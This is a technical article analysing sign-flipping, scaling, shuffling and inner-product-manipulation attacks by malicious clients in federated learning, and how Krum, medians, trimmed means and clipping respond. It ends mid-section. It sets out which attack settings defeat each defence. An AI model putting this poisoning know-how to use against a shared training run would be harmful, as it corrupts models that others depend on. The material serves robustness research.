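# Sign-flipping and shuffling attacks on federated gradient updates, and how aggregation rules respond

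## Federated training and the rules that combine client updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each hold a private dataset, and a central server holds the shared model. Each client computes a correction to the model from its own data and uploads only that correction, called an update. The server combines the updates into one and applies it to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photographs and typed messages on a phone make good training data but are often too private to collect.

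The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot recompute an update to check it, and a dishonest client can send anything. Two of the simplest attacks are to reverse every sign in the honest update and to shuffle its entries. Both leave the update's norm unchanged, and a client can carry out either without knowing anything about the other clients. How much harm they do depends heavily on the rule the server uses to combine updates.

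### One round of training

A neural network is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, form a vector $w$ with $d$ entries. Even a small image classifier has more than a million parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on given examples. Its gradient, also a vector with $d$ entries, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from $w$.

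In round $t$, the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to all clients or a random fraction of them. Each of these clients computes an update from its own data and sends it back. The server then combines the updates into one with a function called the aggregation rule, and changes the model using the result.

The simplest update is a single gradient. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its data, or over a random batch of it, and the server takes one step:

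$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $m$ is the total. In FedAvg (federated averaging), each client takes many such steps locally before it reports, and its update is the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with. A client that makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$ takes $E m_k / B$ local steps. FedAvg reduces to FedSGD when each client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch.

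The local steps reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the rounds it needed to reach 99% accuracy. FedSGD needed 626 rounds, while FedAvg with five passes and batches of ten needed 20.

Papers differ in how they write the FedAvg update. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023), the client sends the new model minus the old, and the server adds this difference. In *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), the client sends the old model minus the new, divided by the step size, and the server subtracts the result like a gradient. The sign conventions are equivalent, but the division affects any rule with a length threshold, because a threshold of 10 on the divided update corresponds to a threshold of 10 times the step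 size on the undivided one.

### IID and non-IID data

The figure of 20 rounds came from an experiment in which every client held a random sample of the same digits. Such data are IID (independent and identically distributed). Each client's loss equals, in expectation, the loss over all clients' data, so honest updates differ only by sampling noise. Real clients' data are rarely IID, because people photograph different things and write differently. With non-IID data, one client's loss may be an arbitrarily poor approximation of the overall loss, and honest updates differ even when each client computes its own perfectly.

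Experimenters usually create non-IID data from an ordinary dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two, so most clients saw only two digits. With the same settings, FedAvg took 229 rounds, compared with 20 on IID data. A more recent method divides the examples of each class separately among the clients, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over ways of splitting a whole. Its parameter, α, controls how uneven the split is. At α = 0.1, a common choice, some clients have no examples of some classes.

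### Byzantine clients and what they know

A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector, through malice or fault. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Of $n$ clients, $f$ are Byzantine, a fraction of $f/n$. Nearly all the theory assumes $f < n/2$, because if half the clients could be dishonest, they could behave exactly like an honest population with different data, and no formula could tell the two halves apart. Li, Ngai and Voigt have every client take part in every round because a random selection might contain a Byzantine majority.

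The usual threat model assumes powerful attackers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates before choosing their own, and coordinate with one another. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, assume the same but require the set of Byzantine clients to stay fixed throughout training. The server has much less information. In the setting of Ergisi and colleagues, it knows the total number of clients $n$ and the number of Byzantine clients $f$, but has no clean data for testing updates. Even assuming that the server knows $f$ is generous, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses rules that use an estimate instead.

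These assumptions are useful in proofs because a guarantee against an all-knowing attacker also holds against every weaker one. A more typical attacker sees little beyond the current model, which every participant must see. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies attackers as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much of the model they can inspect, and treats the grey-box case as the most general.

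Four corruptions matter here, each of which starts from the honest update $x$ that the client would otherwise have sent:

- A sign flip sends $-x$, and a scaled sign flip also multiplies its length.
- A shuffle sends the entries of $x$ in a random order.
- A noise attack adds random values to $x$, or sends random values in its place.
- A scaling attack sends $x$ multiplied by a large positive number.

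Sign-flipping and shuffling attacks do not require an all-knowing attacker. Inner product manipulation (IPM) does, because its colluding clients must know the average honest update to send a negative multiple of it. Sign flipping is a standard test. Li, Ngai and Voigt include it among their attacks, as do Ergisi and colleagues, but neither group includes shuffling.

### The aggregation rules

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the updates that arrive in one round. The default rule is the mean,

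$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i,$$

whose rationale is that the independent errors of honest clients cancel when the server averages them. It has no defence whatever. Blanchard and colleagues prove this in one line: if client $n$ wants the server to end up with some vector $U$, and knows the other updates, it sends $nU - \sum_{i<n} x_i$, and the mean is then exactly $U$. The same trick works against any fixed weighted sum in which that client's weight is not zero.

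Their own proposal, Krum, rests on the idea that honest updates lie close together, so an update with many near neighbours is probably honest or at least harmless. It selects a single update:

$$\mathrm{Krum} = x_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $x_i$. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the sum ran over all updates, two colluders could defeat it: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average, which has the smallest sum of squared distances by construction. The original proof needs $2f + 2 < n$. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) counts one neighbour more and covers every $f < n/2$.

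Multi-Krum averages $q$ well-placed updates, on the reasoning that a single update throws away the noise reduction that averaging brings:

$$\text{Multi-Krum} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in M} x_i$$

Blanchard and colleagues fill the set $M$ by running Krum, moving the update it selects into $M$, and repeating this on the remaining updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) instead takes the $q$ updates with the lowest scores, which takes less computation.

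Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, treat each of the $d$ entries as a separate problem in one dimension. For entry $k$, the coordinate-wise median is

$$[\mathrm{med}]_k = \mathrm{median}(x_{1,k}, \dots, x_{n,k})$$

and its rationale is that a minority cannot push a median beyond the range of the honest values. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the set $U_k$ of those that remain:

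$$[\mathrm{trmean}]_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)n}\sum_{v \in U_k} v$$

The trimmed mean averages more of the values than the median does but still discards extremes. Ergisi and colleagues drop $f$ values at each end, which removes every Byzantine value if all of them are extreme. Because both rules work entry by entry, the resulting vector may not resemble any client's update.

The geometric median carries the ordinary median over to whole vectors:

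$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert z - x_i \rVert$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of its distances to the client updates. Because the distances are not squared, an update a thousand times further away has no more influence on the result than a near one. The median has no closed-form solution, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which takes a weighted mean of the updates, sets each new weight to one over the update's distance from that mean, and repeats. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero. Three repetitions are common, as in *FedSECA* (2024).

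Clipping shortens updates and discards none. Norm clipping with threshold $M$ averages the vectors

$$\frac{x_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert x_i \rVert / M)}$$

so that an update longer than $M$ keeps its direction and shrinks to length $M$, while a shorter one passes unchanged. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) motivates it by attackers who boost their updates to outweigh everyone else's, and assumes that the attacker knows $M$ and stays just inside it.

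Centred clipping, due to Karimireddy and colleagues, limits distance from a reference point $v$ where norm clipping limits distance from zero:

$$v' = v + \frac{c_1(x_1 - v) + \dots + c_n(x_n - v)}{n}, \qquad c_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

The starting point for $v$ is the previous round's aggregate, and the server may run the step once or several times, putting $v'$ in place of $v$ each time. To limit any one client's influence, each step lets a client move the result by at most $\tau/n$, whatever it sends.

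Karimireddy and colleagues designed this rule after finding that Krum and the two medians can fail with no attacker present. If an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0, but a median or Krum must return +1 or −1, however many clients there are. In a less artificial test, they sampled MNIST so that half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed the next, and so on. Models trained with the same rules learned only the two most common digits.

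Li, Ngai and Voigt found something similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 20 honest clients, strongly non-IID data and FedSGD, the mean and the trimmed mean both reached 81% accuracy, the geometric median reached 17%, and Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached 10%, the same as random guessing. The trimmed mean's result may overstate how well the rule handles such data. On MNIST, its scores without attackers equal those of the mean to two decimals in all four settings, as they would if $f$ had been set to 0 and the rule had trimmed nothing.

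A second criticism is that most of these rules use only the current round's updates, so an attacker can hide a small change within the normal variation among honest updates and repeat it each round until the effect adds up. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores earlier rounds can fully converge under this attack. They recommend that clients send momentum, a running average of their own recent gradients, because it reduces the variation that an attacker can exploit.

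The table compares the rules on a small example from *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing such rules. The example has three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose average is (4, 5, 6). A fourth client sends that average with its signs flipped, (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed-mean result is the library's printed output, and the other results are calculated from the rules' definitions.

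| Rule | What the result depends on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | every entry, without limit | (2, 2.5, 3) |
| Krum (with the extra neighbour) | distances between updates | (4, 5, 6) |
| Multi-Krum, $q = 3$ | distances between updates | (4, 5, 6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | the order of single entries | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | the order and size of single entries | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) |
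| Geometric median | distances from a central point | (4, 5, 6) |
| Norm clipping, $M = 8.8$ | length | (1.36, 1.76, 2.17) |
| Centred clipping, one step from (4, 5, 6), $\tau = 5.2$ | distance from a reference point | (3.41, 4.26, 5.11) |

The perfect scores are partly a result of how the example was set up. One honest update exactly equals the honest average, which is ideal for Krum and the geometric median but will not happen with real data and a million entries. Centred clipping started from the correct answer. Norm clipping does worse than the plain mean because it leaves the flipped update, of length 8.77, unchanged and shortens only the honest update (7, 8, 9), of length 13.9.

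### Direction, and signal against noise

No rule in the table uses direction by itself. The standard measure of direction is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\langle x, y\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). For (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) the inner product is 32 and the lengths are 3.74 and 8.77, so the similarity is 0.97. For (1, 2, 3) and the flipped update (−4, −5, −6) it is −0.97. Distance-based rules feel direction only in combination with length, through the identity

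$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert\cos(x,y).$$

Some defences use cosine similarity directly. Li, Ngai and Voigt test one that sorts clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the updates from the larger group. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this defence does not filter out an attacker who sends an honest direction at a hundred times the honest length. Li, Ngai and Voigt therefore add norm clipping, which limits the length of each update. SignGuard, another filter, also counts the positive and negative entries in each update.

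Whether any of these rules can separate honest updates from dishonest ones depends on how tightly the honest updates cluster. The signal-to-noise ratio measures this as the squared length of the average honest update divided by the expected squared distance of an honest update from that average. In the toy case, the squared length is 16 + 25 + 36 = 77. The squared distances are 27, 0 and 27, with a mean of 18, so the ratio is 77/18, or about 4.3. Larger batches raise the ratio because averaging over $b$ independent examples divides the sampling noise by $b$. Non-IID data lower it because disagreement between clients also counts as noise, and no batch size removes that disagreement.

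Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum under a condition of exactly this kind. With IID data, the signal-to-noise ratio must exceed

$$c(n,f) = 2n + \frac{2f^2\,(n-f)}{n-2f-2}$$

and Krum's expected output then lies within an angle $\alpha$ of the true gradient, where $\sin^2\alpha$ is $c(n,f)$ divided by the ratio. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states the same condition upside down, as a limit on noise relative to signal. The numbers are demanding. For 20 clients of whom 5 are Byzantine, $c$ is about 134, and even with no Byzantine client it is 40. To bring the angle down to 30 degrees with those 5 attackers, the ratio would have to be 535.

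The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work when the ratio is well below the threshold, but without a guarantee. The condition also gets harder to meet as training succeeds, because near a good solution the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise does not, which lowers the ratio of gradient to noise. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claim only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, Byzantine clients can use the noise to bias which update the server picks.

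## Theory: sign flipping and scaling act along the honest direction

Sign-flipping and scaling attacks both multiply a client's honest update by a factor. The factor is −1 for a plain flip, some other negative number for a scaled flip, and a large positive number for a scaling attack. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) models corruption this way, with an attacker who draws a new factor each round from a fixed distribution. The paper observes that a server that knew the factor could divide by it, so a flipped update is as informative as an honest one. Its method therefore gives each client a weight that may be negative. The server learns this weight by comparing the client's gradients with one it computes on its own small, clean dataset.

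The common aggregation rules have no clean dataset and cannot correct the sign of a flipped update. On average, their output is still a multiple of the honest direction, or close to one, and that multiple measures most of the damage. Training proceeds normally when the multiple is 1 and stalls when it is 0, while a negative multiple increases the loss.

### Three procedures that share a name

Papers use "sign flipping" for three different attacks. The simplest negates the finished update. *SpectralKrum* (2025) defines sign flipping this way and calls it a baseline, not a sophisticated attack. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies the negated update by 4.

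Li, Ngai and Voigt negate the gradient in FedSGD, which is the same thing, but in FedAvg their attackers flip the sign at every local step. Such a client climbs the loss for the whole of its local training, and climbing is not the mirror image of descending. Suppose the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature $\lambda$, the local step size is $\eta$, and the model starts at distance $u$ from the minimum. After $T$ steps an honest client is at distance $u(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ and a climbing client at $u(1+\eta\lambda)^T$. The climbing client's update is longer than the honest one by the factor

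$$s = \frac{(1+\eta\lambda)^T - 1}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}.$$

For ten steps with $\eta\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is 1.09, so the update is close to a plain flip. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, the factor is 2.4 after ten steps and 117 after fifty. Real losses do not grow as regularly as a quadratic, and the factor differs between directions of high and low curvature, so the climbing update is not an exact multiple of the honest one. It behaves roughly like a scaled flip, with a scale that the attacker did not choose.

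The third procedure negates the model itself. Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, describe their attack as switching the sign of the weights. Taken literally, a client that should return $w + \Delta$, the current model plus its honest change, returns $-(w+\Delta)$. Written as an update, this is $-2w - \Delta$. The change $\Delta$ from one round is usually small compared with $w$, so the first term dominates and the attack has little to do with the honest direction. If a fraction $b$ of clients does this and the server takes the mean, the new model is

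$$(1-b)(w+\Delta) - b(w+\Delta) = (1-2b)(w+\Delta).$$

If a quarter of the clients are malicious, the model shrinks by half every round, and local training would have to double the weights to offset this. Otmani and colleagues remark that the attack escapes some defences because it leaves the magnitude of the weights unchanged. The model the client sends does have the same magnitude, but the corresponding update is about twice as long as the model, which makes it an obvious outlier for any rule that compares distances between updates.

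From here on, a flip means a negated finished update unless the text says otherwise.

### The mean, and when training reverses

Let $g$ be the average honest update, and suppose honest client $i$ sends $x_i = g + e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent and average to zero. The attackers hold ordinary data, so each of them also computes an update of this kind, and then sends $-s$ times it. With a Byzantine fraction $b = f/n$, the expected mean is

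$$(1-b)\,g - b\,s\,g = \bigl(1 - b(1+s)\bigr)\,g.$$

Training therefore reverses when $b > 1/(1+s)$. Attackers must control more than half the clients with a plain flip ($s = 1$), or more than a fifth with $s = 4$. A single attacker among 20 clients must use $s > 19$.

With 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, a plain flip reduces the expected mean update to $0.5g$, a flip with $s = 3$ reduces it to zero, and one with $s = 4$ reverses it to $-0.25g$. The server could offset the plain flip by doubling its step size, but that would double the noise too. Negating an update does not change the size of its error, so the noise in the mean stays the same while the signal halves. The ratio of squared signal to noise variance therefore falls to a quarter, as if the server were averaging only 5 honest clients. At $s = 3$ the noise has three times its usual variance and there is no signal, so the model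 follows a random walk.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, use the same factor of 4 as Karakulev and colleagues, and both groups test 4 and 8 attackers among 20 clients. The formula predicts that the updates cancel exactly with 4 attackers and average to $-g$ with 8. Both groups report that plain averaging fails in both cases. This agrees with the prediction but is a weak test of it, because final accuracy does not show whether a useless model drifted at random or was pushed toward higher loss.

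Scaling without a flip lengthens the expected update. If the 5 attackers send 10 times their honest updates, the expected mean is $0.75g + 2.5g = 3.25g$, which has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 3.25. Gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$ diverges when the step size exceeds $2/\lambda$, so the attack makes training diverge if the server's step size was above about $0.62/\lambda$. Below that, the model still converges and may converge faster, though with more noise, because a few clients now dominate the average.

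### Median and trimmed mean

Analyzing the mean requires only the assumption that errors average out, but analyzing the other rules requires a fuller model. Unless a source is named, the results below for those other rules are derived from the rules' definitions rather than taken from published theorems or measurements.

For the coordinate-wise rules, take one entry of the update and suppose that its honest values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m > 0$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$. Flipped values then have mean $-m$ and the same spread. With many clients, the median settles at the value $z$ that has half of all the values below it:

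$$(1-b)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-m}{\sigma}\right) + b\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z+m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac12$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

If the signal is strong, with $m$ several times $\sigma$, all the flipped values lie below all the honest ones. The overall median is then the honest value with a share $(\tfrac12 - b)/(1-b)$ of the honest values below it. At $b = 0.25$ that share is a third, so the median is $m - 0.43\sigma$. Its shortfall does not grow with $m$, whereas the mean falls short by half of $m$.

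If the signal is weak, with $m$ much smaller than $\sigma$, the two groups of values overlap almost completely. Expanding the equation for small $m$ gives $z \approx (1-2b)m$, which is the same as the mean's result, so the median gives no protection.

The trimmed mean behaves much the same way when the server trims the right amount. If the signal is strong and the server drops a quarter of the values at each end, it removes every flipped value but also the highest third of the honest ones. The remaining values average $m - 0.55\sigma$, which is slightly worse than the median. The table gives the results at $b = 0.25$ for signals of different strength, in units of $\sigma$.

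| Honest average $m$ | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean, a quarter dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.57 | 4.45 |

The top row does not depend on the Gaussian assumption. If the noise is symmetric, flipping does not change its distribution, so when $m$ is tiny, a flipped value looks like an honest value from a client with a very slightly different average. If a rule treats all clients alike and its output shifts by $c$ when every input shifts by $c$, then a small shift in any one client's average must move the output by $1/n$ of that shift. The total is therefore $(1-2b)m$ for every such rule, including the mean, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. A server that uses only the current round's updates cannot change this result by choosing a different rule of this kind,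 although for rules that compare whole vectors the signal has to be weaker still before the result applies.

If the server trims fewer values from each end than there are attackers, the trimmed mean has the same weakness as the plain mean. Suppose the server drops 4 values at each end but there are 5 attackers. With a strong signal, one flipped value stays among the 12 that the server averages. Ignoring the honest spread, the result is about $(11 - s)m/12$, so a large enough $s$ can push it arbitrarily far in the direction opposite to $m$.

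Scaling up a flip does not help against the median. For a weak signal the median becomes

$$z \approx \frac{1-2b}{1-b+b/s}\,m,$$

which at $b = 0.25$ is $0.5m$ for a plain flip and $0.62m$ for $s = 4$. Amplifying the flip also amplifies its noise, which scatters the attackers' values far from the centre on both sides, and a far value pulls on a median no harder than a near one. A smaller flip does more damage. At $s = 0.1$ the median falls to $0.15m$, because the attackers' values pile up near zero and hold it there.

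No choice of $s$ reverses the sign of the median on average while attackers are in the minority. Suppose an honest client's entry has the correct sign with probability $p > 1/2$. A flipper's entry then has the correct sign with probability $1-p$ for any $s$. The expected share of correct signs is $(1-b)p + b(1-p)$, which exceeds $1/2$ whenever $b < 1/2$. With only 20 clients, the median will still have the wrong sign by chance for some weak entries in any given round.

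Positive scaling by 10 hardly affects the median either. It moves the median up by $0.43\sigma$ in a strong entry and from $m$ to $1.29m$ in a weak one, while the mean moves to $3.25m$. *SpectralKrum* states without qualification that coordinate-wise defences resist sign flips. This analysis supports that claim for amplified flips, but for plain flips only in entries where the signal is well above the noise.

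### Krum

Krum depends on distances between whole updates. Let $V$ be the expected squared length of an honest error $e_i$, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho = \lVert g\rVert^2/V$. In a vector with very many entries the random parts of a squared distance largely average out, and each squared distance is close to its expected value. For plain flips these are, in units of $V$:

- 2 between two honest updates
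- $2 + 4\rho$ between an honest update and a flipped one
- 2 between two flipped updates from attackers who act independently
- 0 between two flipped updates from attackers who send the same vector

With 20 clients and 5 attackers, a Krum score adds up the 13 smallest distances. An honest update has 14 honest neighbours to choose from and scores 26. An independent flipped update has 4 flipped neighbours and must take the other 9 from the honest group, so it scores

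$$4 \cdot 2 + 9\,(2+4\rho) = 26 + 36\rho.$$

Honest updates score better on average, but when $\rho$ is very small, the gap of $36\rho$ is much smaller than the random variation between scores. Krum then picks almost at random, and a quarter of the updates it picks are flipped.

The attackers can improve on this by agreeing to send one vector, for instance the flipped update of any one member. They need no knowledge of the honest clients for this. The 4 distances among themselves drop to zero, and the score becomes $18 + 36\rho$. This is lower than the honest 26 whenever $\rho < 8/36$, or about 0.22. Krum then returns a reversed update every round. In general, identical flips win when

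$$\rho < \frac{f-1}{2(n-2f-1)}.$$

The threshold rises to 1.17 with 8 attackers among 20 and is only 0.03 with 2. The same arithmetic gives identical shuffled updates a higher threshold, since they lie closer to the honest ones. Multi-Krum is also vulnerable, because if it averages the 15 lowest-scoring updates, it includes all 5 identical flips. The result is about $g/3$, worse than the $g/2$ of the undefended mean.

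Scaling up an update also makes it easier for Krum to reject. A flip with $s = 4$ lies at a squared distance of at least $17V$ from every honest update, so Krum never selects it, even if all 5 attackers send the same vector. A positive scaling by 10 fails for the same reason. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) tested an extreme case in which 6 of 20 clients sent the negative sum of all the honest gradients, multiplied by $10^{20}$. The mean could not tolerate this attack, while Krum reached the same accuracy as it did without the attack, but more slowly.

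Shrinking the flip, on the other hand, beats Krum without coordination. At $s = 0.5$, independent attackers send shorter vectors, which lie closer to one another and, at low $\rho$, closer to the honest updates too. Their score is $13.25 + 20.25\rho$, which is below 26 for $\rho$ up to about 0.63.

These thresholds assume that distances are close to their expected values, that errors are independent across clients, and that attackers have typical data. The first assumption is the most doubtful, since gradient noise in a neural network may be concentrated in relatively few directions, which would make distances vary more than the number of entries suggests. The threshold of 0.22 is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is far below the ratio of 134 that the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues requires for the same 20 clients. For ratios between the two, the theorem gives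 no guarantee, but the aggregation rule should still reject plain flips, even identical ones.

The signal-to-noise ratio also helps reconcile two claims that look contradictory. *SpectralKrum* says flips can destabilise Krum under non-IID data, as the model predicts, because such data lower the ratio. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that Krum and the geometric median did no better against flips than the plain mean, as expected of any rule of this kind when the ratio is low enough.

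### What clipping removes and what it leaves

Norm clipping limits the length of each update. Suppose honest updates have length $\ell$ and the clipping threshold is $M \ge \ell$. However much an attacker scales its update, the clipped version is at most $M/\ell$ times as long as an honest one, so $M/\ell$ replaces $s$ in the formula for the mean. If $M = \ell$, every scaled flip becomes a plain flip, a minority cannot reverse training, and a positive scaling by 10 has no effect. If $M = 2\ell$, a third of the clients can cancel the honest signal. If a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, they can reverse training only if $M > 3\ell$.

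A plain flip changes only direction, which clipping leaves alone, so the mean of clipped updates is still $(1-2b)g$ at best.

Centred clipping can do somewhat better, since it measures length from a reference point $v$. If $v$ is close to $g$, an honest update lies at a squared distance of about $V$ and a flipped one at about $(1+4\rho)V$, so the rule shortens the flipped update more. How much more depends on the clipping radius $\tau$. If the server repeats the clipping step until $v$ stops moving, and $\tau$ is larger than every distance, the result is the plain mean. If $\tau$ is smaller than every distance, each client's contribution has the same length, and the result is the geometric median. Intermediate values of $\tau$ give results between the two.

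At the geometric-median end, a plain flip by a quarter of the clients again reduces the output to $0.5g$ when the signal is very weak. The output is about $0.7g$ at $\rho = 1$, and with a strong signal it falls short of $g$ by a fixed amount, about $0.35\sqrt{V}$. To get this benefit, the server must choose $\tau$ well and start from a good $v$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* objects that this requires knowing the noise level in advance and having an initial estimate of the honest average with a known error, and that a server normally has neither.

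Li, Xu and colleagues remove the effect of length more completely. In their method, clients send models, and the server moves each of its parameters by a fixed amount towards each client's value, using only the sign of the difference. A client that multiplies its model by −4 or by −4,000 can therefore move each parameter by at most that fixed amount in each update.

### Inner product manipulation

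*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) introduced IPM, in which every attacker sends $-\epsilon$ times the average honest update, with the same $\epsilon > 0$. An independent flipper negates its own noisy update, while the colluders in IPM negate an average, which reduces the noise. If all honest updates were identical, IPM would be a flip with $s = \epsilon$. When they differ, the two attacks still have the same expected effect on the mean if $s = \epsilon$. The condition Li, Ngai and Voigt give for IPM to reverse the mean, $\epsilon > n/f - 1$, is equivalent to the threshold $b > 1/(1+\epsilon)$.

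The difference affects rules that rely on the spread of the updates, such as the median. All the attackers agree on the sign of every entry, including the weak entries where independent flippers would often disagree. If $\epsilon$ is large enough to put their values below all the honest ones, and a quarter of the updates are Byzantine, the median is $m - 0.43\sigma$ even where $m$ is small, so it is negative wherever $m < 0.43\sigma$. Xie and colleagues give a small example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and attackers at −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1.

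Their theorem covers the worst case, in which there is one fewer attacker than honest clients. The median is then the smallest honest value in each entry, and the attack reverses the expected median if every entry of $g$ is smaller in magnitude than $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$, where $h$ is the number of honest clients. For 13 honest clients and 12 attackers, this bound is $0.29\sigma$. The bound holds for any distribution, but for Gaussian values the attack succeeds up to about $1.67\sigma$. The geometric median also reverses if a quarter of the clients send a very long reversed vector and $\rho$ falls below about 0.125.

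Krum calls for the opposite choice of $\epsilon$. Colluders who send exactly $-\epsilon g$ have no distance between them and no noise of their own, so each lies at a squared distance of only $(1+\epsilon)^2\rho + 1$ from an honest update, in units of $V$. With 5 of 20 attacking, they win when

$$\rho < \frac{1.9}{(1+\epsilon)^2}.$$

This is 0.47 for $\epsilon = 1$ and 1.6 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, compared with 0.22 for identical plain flips. Xie and colleagues also show, by theorem and experiment, that large reversed vectors break the median and small ones break Krum. Their theorem for Krum is much more conservative than this calculation. It assumes the most attackers Krum permits ($n - 2f = 3$) and requires more than $2(\epsilon+2)^2/\epsilon^2 + 2$ honest clients, a threshold of 20 for $\epsilon = 1$ and 884 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 14 honest clients and 11 attackers.

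When $\epsilon$ is small, a defence that fails can do more harm than no defence. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* uses $\epsilon = 0.1$ in its experiments. If a quarter of the clients attack at that setting, the undefended mean is $0.725g$, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. If Krum selects an attacker's gradient, it returns $-0.1g$, and the loss slowly increases.

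Xie and colleagues conclude that many guarantees bound the wrong quantity. These guarantees limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient $g$, but the loss falls only if the inner product of the two is positive. Near a solution, where $g$ is small, an error of fixed size can exceed $g$ and make the aggregate point in the opposite direction. They propose defining Byzantine tolerance as a non-negative expected inner product. Their criticism applies less well to Krum than to the median, because Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum already includes a positive inner product. The attack can succeed against Krum only where that guarantee's condition on noise fails. But with 25 clients and 11 attackers, the condition requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 3,438, so in practice it nearly always fails.

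More recent theory still bounds the output's distance from the honest average, but relative to the spread of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule robust with coefficient $\nu$ (it writes $\kappa$) if, whatever the attackers send, the squared distance between the output and the honest average is at most $\nu$ times the average squared deviation of the honest updates. If $\rho > \nu$, the error is shorter than the honest average, so the output cannot point backwards. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.5 for 5 attackers among 20. For these numbers, the coefficients listed by Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* are 24 for Krum, 12 for the trimmed mean, 9 for the geometric median and 2 for a variant of centred clipping. These are upper bounds against the worst possible attack, so a rule with a coefficient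 of 24 may well survive flips at a ratio of 1.

The server can also raise the ratio itself by using momentum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* proves that the momentums of honest clients draw closer together as training proceeds. For a gradient that changes slowly, a momentum coefficient of 0.9 divides the variance of the sampling noise by 19. Identical flips would then beat Krum only if the ratio for single gradients were below about 0.012, instead of 0.22. Momentum does not reduce the part of $V$ that comes from differences between the clients' data.

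## Theory: shuffling and noise act almost at right angles to the honest direction

A flipped update lies on the same line as the honest one, so the damage can be written as a multiple of $g$. A randomly shuffled update contains the same numbers as the honest update but is nearly perpendicular to it. In a network with a million parameters, the angle between the two is usually within a tenth of a degree of 90.

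This section uses the same model and notation as for flips, again with 5 Byzantine clients among 20. Results without a named source are predictions derived from that model and the aggregation rules' definitions. No experiment cited in this section tests a shuffle.

### What a shuffle keeps

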